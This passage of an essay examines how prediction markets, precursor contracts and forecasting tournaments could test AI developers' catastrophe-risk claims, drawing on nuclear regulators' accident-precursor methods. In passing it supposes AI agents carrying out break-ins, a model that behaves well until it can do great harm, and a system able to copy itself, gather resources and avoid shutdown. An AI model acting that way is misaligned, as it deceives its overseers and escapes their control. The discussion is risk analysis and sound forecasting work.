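Defenders of prediction markets reply that investors already profit from disasters through the stock market, and that a warning that saves lives justifies some bad taste. The second argument depends on how much the warning adds. The public would learn little more from a contract on ten deaths in a hospital cyberattack than from one on the hospital closing for a day, which doesn't pay anyone for a death. Sponsors could give up death contracts and lose little information, and after 2003 they have a practical reason to do so.

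Another objection is that a market might pay people to cause the event. After 11 September 2001, some people suspected that terrorists had profited by betting against airline shares, but the 9/11 Commission found innocent explanations for the suspicious trades. This is mildly reassuring, since the share markets offered far larger profits than a small AI contract would, though hackers who work for money may be easier to tempt than terrorists.

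Prices could also help attackers. Suppose a contract on the theft of a developer's model weights, the files that make up a trained model, jumps from 3 cents to 30. Journalists learn that something may be wrong, but so do other hackers, perhaps before the company has fixed the weakness. Security researchers usually avoid this by telling the company before they publish. Traders can't do the same, because they make money by acting before everyone else.

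Contracts on the whole industry would reduce this danger, since a rising price wouldn't identify the vulnerable company, but they would be much less useful for checking one developer's risk report. For theft and break-ins, the danger may be a good reason to leave out company names even where the law would allow them.

### Forecasting without stakes

Platforms where nobody stakes money, such as Manifold and Metaculus, can ask questions that an exchange can't list. Metaculus could ask for the probability of an AI-enabled attack that kills ten people, and someone who caused the attack would gain little more from the forecast than a better score. These platforms can also ask broad questions and rely on human judgement to resolve them, since nobody would lose money over a disputed answer.

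Without money, however, people have less reason to correct a bad forecast. A platform can partly compensate by recruiting forecasters with good records, publishing their scores and asking them to explain large changes to their forecasts. It can also offer prizes without charging an entry fee, which looks much less like betting. A large prize, though, would restore some of the incentive to cause the event.

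A sponsor could confront a developer with forecasts from both kinds of platform. Traders on an exchange could bet money on whether a regulator will fine the developer. Because the exchange couldn't list a contract on a deadly attack by the developer's models, forecasters on Metaculus could estimate the chance of one, first overall and then assuming the regulator imposes the fine.

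## What a priced precursor says about catastrophe

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe this year at 0.1%. An exchange can't usefully list a contract on the catastrophe, but it can list one on a precursor, such as a serious break-in by one of the developer's AI agents. If that contract pays $1 and trades at 20 cents, the price implies about a 20% chance of a break-in. Whether that conflicts with the developer's estimate depends on how likely a break-in is to end in catastrophe.

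Write *C* for the catastrophe and *E* for the precursor event. By the rules of probability,

$$P(C)=P(E)\,P(C\mid E)+P(\text{no }E)\,P(C\mid \text{no }E).$$

The market gives a rough value for *P(E)*, and subtracting it from 1 gives *P(no E)*. It can't give the chance of catastrophe if the precursor occurs or the chance if it doesn't, because a contract on either would still pay out only after a catastrophe.

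At a price of 20 cents, the first product alone reaches 0.1% when *P(C | E)* is 0.5%. The developer's claim can therefore be true only if at most 1 in 200 such break-ins would lead to catastrophe. That limit applies only if no catastrophe could happen without a break-in. If a year without a break-in carried a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the limit would fall to 0.3%.

Suppose experts' estimates of *P(C | E)* run from 0.1% to 10%. The break-in path then contributes between 0.02% and 2% to the total risk. The developer's 0.1% looks cautious at the bottom of that range and is too low by a factor of 20 at the top. Critics can use the price to ask why the developer believes that at least 199 in 200 such break-ins would stop short of catastrophe, though the price doesn't refute the developer's claim. Engineers can examine the answer, because it depends on particular safeguards and how often they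 fail.

Errors in the price matter much less than not knowing this link. If the true chance of a break-in were 10% instead of 20%, the limit would be 1%, and if it were 40%, the limit would be 0.25%. That is a fourfold range, compared with the experts' hundredfold range.

The time periods also have to match. A break-in in December leaves little time for a catastrophe before the year ends, so a developer could honestly report a small risk for the year while expecting a much larger one over the decade.

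The equation also limits how much anyone can learn from a precursor. Since *P(C | E)* can't exceed *P(C)* divided by *P(E)*, an event with a 90% chance can raise the probability of catastrophe by at most a ninth when it happens, one with a 20% chance at most fivefold, and one with a 1% chance at most a hundredfold. Sponsors who want informative contracts should therefore choose rare, severe precursors, although the low prices of these contracts are also the hardest to trust.

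### How nuclear regulators estimate the missing number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has estimated a number much like *P(C | E)* for more than four decades. In 1978 a review panel advised it to analyse events that could have led to serious accidents. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

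For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would lead to damage to the reactor core. When equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally classifies an event as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

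The process starts with reports that plant owners must file by law. A contractor screens out about 85% of them. For each event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst marks the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of that plant, allows for what the operators could have done to recover, and recalculates the risk. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

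The risk from a power cut depends on the plant's condition. In a simplified example, a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators won't restore power in time. The overall chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken, the chance is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the same power cut becomes a significant precursor.

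The NRC also rates the safety failings that its inspectors find, and it ties each rating to a range of probabilities:

| Increase in the chance of core damage | Rating |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green: very low safety significance |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White: low to moderate |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow: substantial |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Red: high |

AI developers use "very low" too, but without a range. A plant owner who disagrees with a Green rating knows which number to dispute.

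The NRC lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, only four of them after 1990. The highest chance of core damage on the list is 40%, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The most recent precursor was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the chance of core damage there at 0.6%. In the AI example, a developer that defends its 0.1% is claiming that a break-in would be about as likely to lead to catastrophe as the problems at Davis-Besse were to lead to core damage.

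The 57 probabilities add up to about 1.06, so if the estimates were right, events like these should have produced about one core-damage accident. US commercial plants had one in that period, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because the damage actually happened. The match is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because a true expectation three times as high or as low could easily have produced the same single accident, and because Browns Ferry and one other event make up two-thirds of the total.

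The number of precursors is a poor guide to the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. Two of them carried about 65% of the combined risk, so their average risk was nearly 70 times that of the other 72. A contract on the number of precursors would have counted all 74 equally.

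The long-run fall in precursors is hard to interpret because the NRC's methods have changed. The NRC notes that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events. But its screening in the 1970s and 1980s left out single equipment failures that might count today, so the early totals are probably too low.

Nuclear analysts know a reactor's parts and have decades of records on how often those parts fail, advantages that nobody working on AI has. In the NRC's models, for instance, a backup diesel generator is out of service for maintenance or testing 1.48% of the time. Even so, the programme estimates the probability of core damage rather than of catastrophe, and a damaged core need not harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

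### Risk models for AI

Nuclear risk assessment relies on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this doesn't hold for advanced AI, because people use it for almost anything and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they found no agreement on which kind of risk model suits which AI risk.

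*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed published attempt, presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. For example, 100 attackers making five attempts each per year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to roughly $51 million.

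The modellers estimate what AI adds by linking each factor to scores on tests of hacking ability. An earlier study did this, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by showing security experts the hardest task a model could solve and asking how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a given step. Murray and colleagues used nine human experts for one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used language models playing the part of experts, and one human expert reviewed the models' estimates.

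In the models, current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But the human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts tended to give lower figures with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see where they disagree.

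Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. This assumption can greatly change the result. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent. If the same skill decides all five, so that an attacker passes either every step or none, it succeeds 50% of the time.

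The data are also weak. Jackson and colleagues report that test scores can show whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident databases rarely record what AI contributed to an attack. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to measure what attackers could do without it, and may need to run experiments with recruited participants.

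Yearly damage figures can expose a bad model of frequent harms, but catastrophes are too rare to produce such figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the yearly figures show no change, which would be a clear reason to review it.

Markets could narrow the gap between precursor and catastrophe by pricing some of the steps between them. California's SB 53 puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and traders could still use their winnings after either. Suppose a contract on an AI break-in trades at 20 cents, and another on a break-in that causes $1 billion of damage trades at 2 cents. These prices imply that a break-in has about a 10% chance of causing that much damage. Experts would then only have to estimate the chance that a billion-dollar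 loss leads to something far worse.

No contract or test can check that last step. Abaluck's AI evaluators could do well on the more frequent events he would test them on, such as how much a model can speed up the training of other models, and still be badly wrong about what those events lead to.

### When a precursor price misleads

A low price on a precursor can't establish that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the break-in contract fell to 1 cent, the developer might cite this in support of its 0.1%, but a catastrophe could still come without any precursor that traders had thought of. The price would be just as low for a model that behaved well until it was able to do great harm. A high price, combined with an estimate of *P(C | E)*, can be evidence against a developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.

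Lists of precursors have a related weakness when the danger comes from people. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* points out that if defenders prepare for AI-assisted biological weapons, an attacker may choose something else. The post recommends investing in rapid response to unforeseen emergencies as well as protection against named threats. It also proposes that funders commit money in advance, to be released as a trusted forecast of, say, a billion-dollar AI cyberattack passes 5%, 50% and 75%.

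A precursor can even lower the risk of catastrophe, if it frightens people into acting. For example, the risk of catastrophe over the next five years might be 1% if no serious incident happens this year, but 0.5% if one does, because it leads to stricter safeguards. If the price of the incident contract rose from 20 cents to 40, the implied overall risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.8%. A regulator who took the higher price as a sign of more danger would be mistaken.

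An incident can prompt a response that lowers the risk of catastrophe. Three Mile Island led to the NRC's precursor programme, and OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents in 2026. An incident can also reveal that systems were more dangerous than anyone thought, which raises the estimated risk. Experts who estimate *P(C | E)*, the probability of catastrophe given the precursor event, should therefore state what response they expect.

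Better reporting can raise a contract's price even if the risk stays the same. If a new law increased the share of break-ins that companies disclose in time from 40% to 80%, the price of a contract that requires disclosure would double. Anyone comparing prices over time should therefore check when reporting duties changed.

Developers might also make the traded event less likely without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the 20% chance of a break-in consists of a 19% chance of a minor one, which can't lead to catastrophe, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which leads to catastrophe one time in ten. The risk of catastrophe from break-ins is then 0.1%. If the developer cuts the chance of a minor break-in to 4%, the contract falls from 20 cents to 5 and the company appears four times as safe. But the risk of catastrophe from break-ins is still 0.1%, because *P(C | E)* has risen from 0.5%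 to 2%.

Separate contracts for minor and severe break-ins would reveal this. As another defence, the NRC lets its reviewers select any reported event they think could have led to core damage, even if it fits none of the listed criteria. An exchange could copy this only by letting an independent panel decide which events count, and traders would then be forecasting the panel's judgement as well as the danger.

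### Why traders can't price the catastrophe itself

A contract on the catastrophe would avoid all these problems if its price were honest, but traders care about what their winnings can buy. Take a catastrophe with a true probability of 10%, after which a dollar is worth a tenth of what it is worth now. At a price of $\pi$, a buyer gains $1-\pi$ dollars if it happens, each worth only 10 cents to her, and loses $\pi$ dollars if it doesn't. She breaks even when

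$$0.10\times 0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.90\,\pi,$$

which gives a price of about 1.1 cents. More generally, if the true probability is *p* and money keeps a fraction *m* of its value, the price is

$$\pi=\frac{pm}{pm+1-p}.$$

An outsider can't infer the risk of catastrophe from the price without knowing *m*, the fraction of its value that money would keep after one. A price of 1.1 cents is consistent with a 1.1% risk if money keeps all its value, a 10% risk if it keeps a tenth, and a 53% risk if it keeps a hundredth. If nobody survives to spend the money, *m* is zero and the price is zero whatever the risk.

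A reader of *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* asked why anyone would put real money on a catastrophe when "they literally cannot win". A trader might hope to sell at a higher price before the catastrophe, but whoever buys from her faces the same problem. Betting against catastrophe is easy, since those traders collect if the world survives and won't be alive to pay if it doesn't.

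For smaller disasters, prices can be too high instead. People who lose their income in a crisis may value an extra dollar more than they do now, so they will pay more for a contract that pays out then. If a dollar is worth twice as much after an event with a 10% chance, a $1 contract on that event costs about 18 cents. Prices may therefore overstate the risk of a severe recession even if they understate the risk of the end of civilisation.

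### Ways round the problem

One solution is to pay the pessimist first, while the money is still useful to them. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, $100. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But the bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so its terms reflect trust and ordinary interest as well as beliefs about AI.

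Interest rates could reveal the same beliefs across the whole economy. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g,$$

where $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3% if nobody fears extinction. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%.

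An AI boom that doubled economic growth to 4% would also raise the interest rate to 5%, because people who expect to be rich later save less now. A high rate could therefore mean that savers expect either disaster or prosperity, while a low rate is evidence that they expect neither. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within about 30 years.

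That inference assumes that investors with enough money to move the bond market have thought about AI and act on their conclusions. It's also far too imprecise to check one developer's reported risk. A 0.1% yearly risk adds a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate, and changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily do the same.

Hanson has suggested trading tickets to a refuge, which would keep their value in a disaster. A ticket would admit its holder to a well-stocked shelter during a stated period, and its price would rise as people came to think they might need it. A price of $1,000 implies a risk of 0.1% if a place is worth $1 million to the buyer when disaster strikes, but 1% if it is worth only $100,000 to her. Changes in price are easier to interpret, since a price that doubles in a month suggests that the perceived risk has doubled, provided the refuge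 is no more attractive than before.

The scheme assumes that ticket holders could reach the refuge, that its guards would honour the tickets, and that the refuge would protect them. These assumptions are more plausible for a pandemic than for a hostile AI system that could find the refuge. No market in such tickets appears to exist, so nobody knows how reliable the prices would be.

*Reciprocal scoring* lets forecasters be scored before the outcome is known. Each forecaster gives her own probability and predicts what other forecasters will say, and she scores better the closer that prediction is to their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, used this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They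 worked in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments.

| Median forecast for AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

People who scored well on predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

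If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the world, these lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence of this for short-range questions, but it may not hold for distant ones. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts for years. The method also penalizes anyone who is right for reasons the others don't accept, since her own view is a poor guide to theirs. A developer could exploit this by persuading most forecasters that its models were safe.

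### What the forecasters disagree about

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its probabilities are out of date. The pattern of disagreement is more useful because it suggests how much of the dispute a market on precursors could settle.

Waiting until 2030 would settle almost none of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by then was 35 times the superforecasters', but both groups thought one very unlikely. If none happens, the odds that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts rise by about a third of 1%.

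A survey after the tournament asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that condition. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by 2070, these figures imply that superforecasters put the chance of AGI by then at about 23% and experts put it at about 33%.

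A market could price only the precursor, on which the two groups would then differ by a factor of just 1.5 or so. They would differ by a factor of 6 on *P(C | E)*. The arrival of AGI would widen the gap between their risk estimates from 1.8 percentage points to 5. This calculation is rough because medians don't multiply exactly and the later survey covered extinction from any cause. The results also depend on the choice of precursor. The medians were 1% and 3% when the precursor was instead AI that raised world output by more than 15% in a year.

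The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views searched for precursor questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

One of the project's best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

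The two groups were closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous, and contracts on the speed of AI progress can at least settle within the traders' lifetimes.
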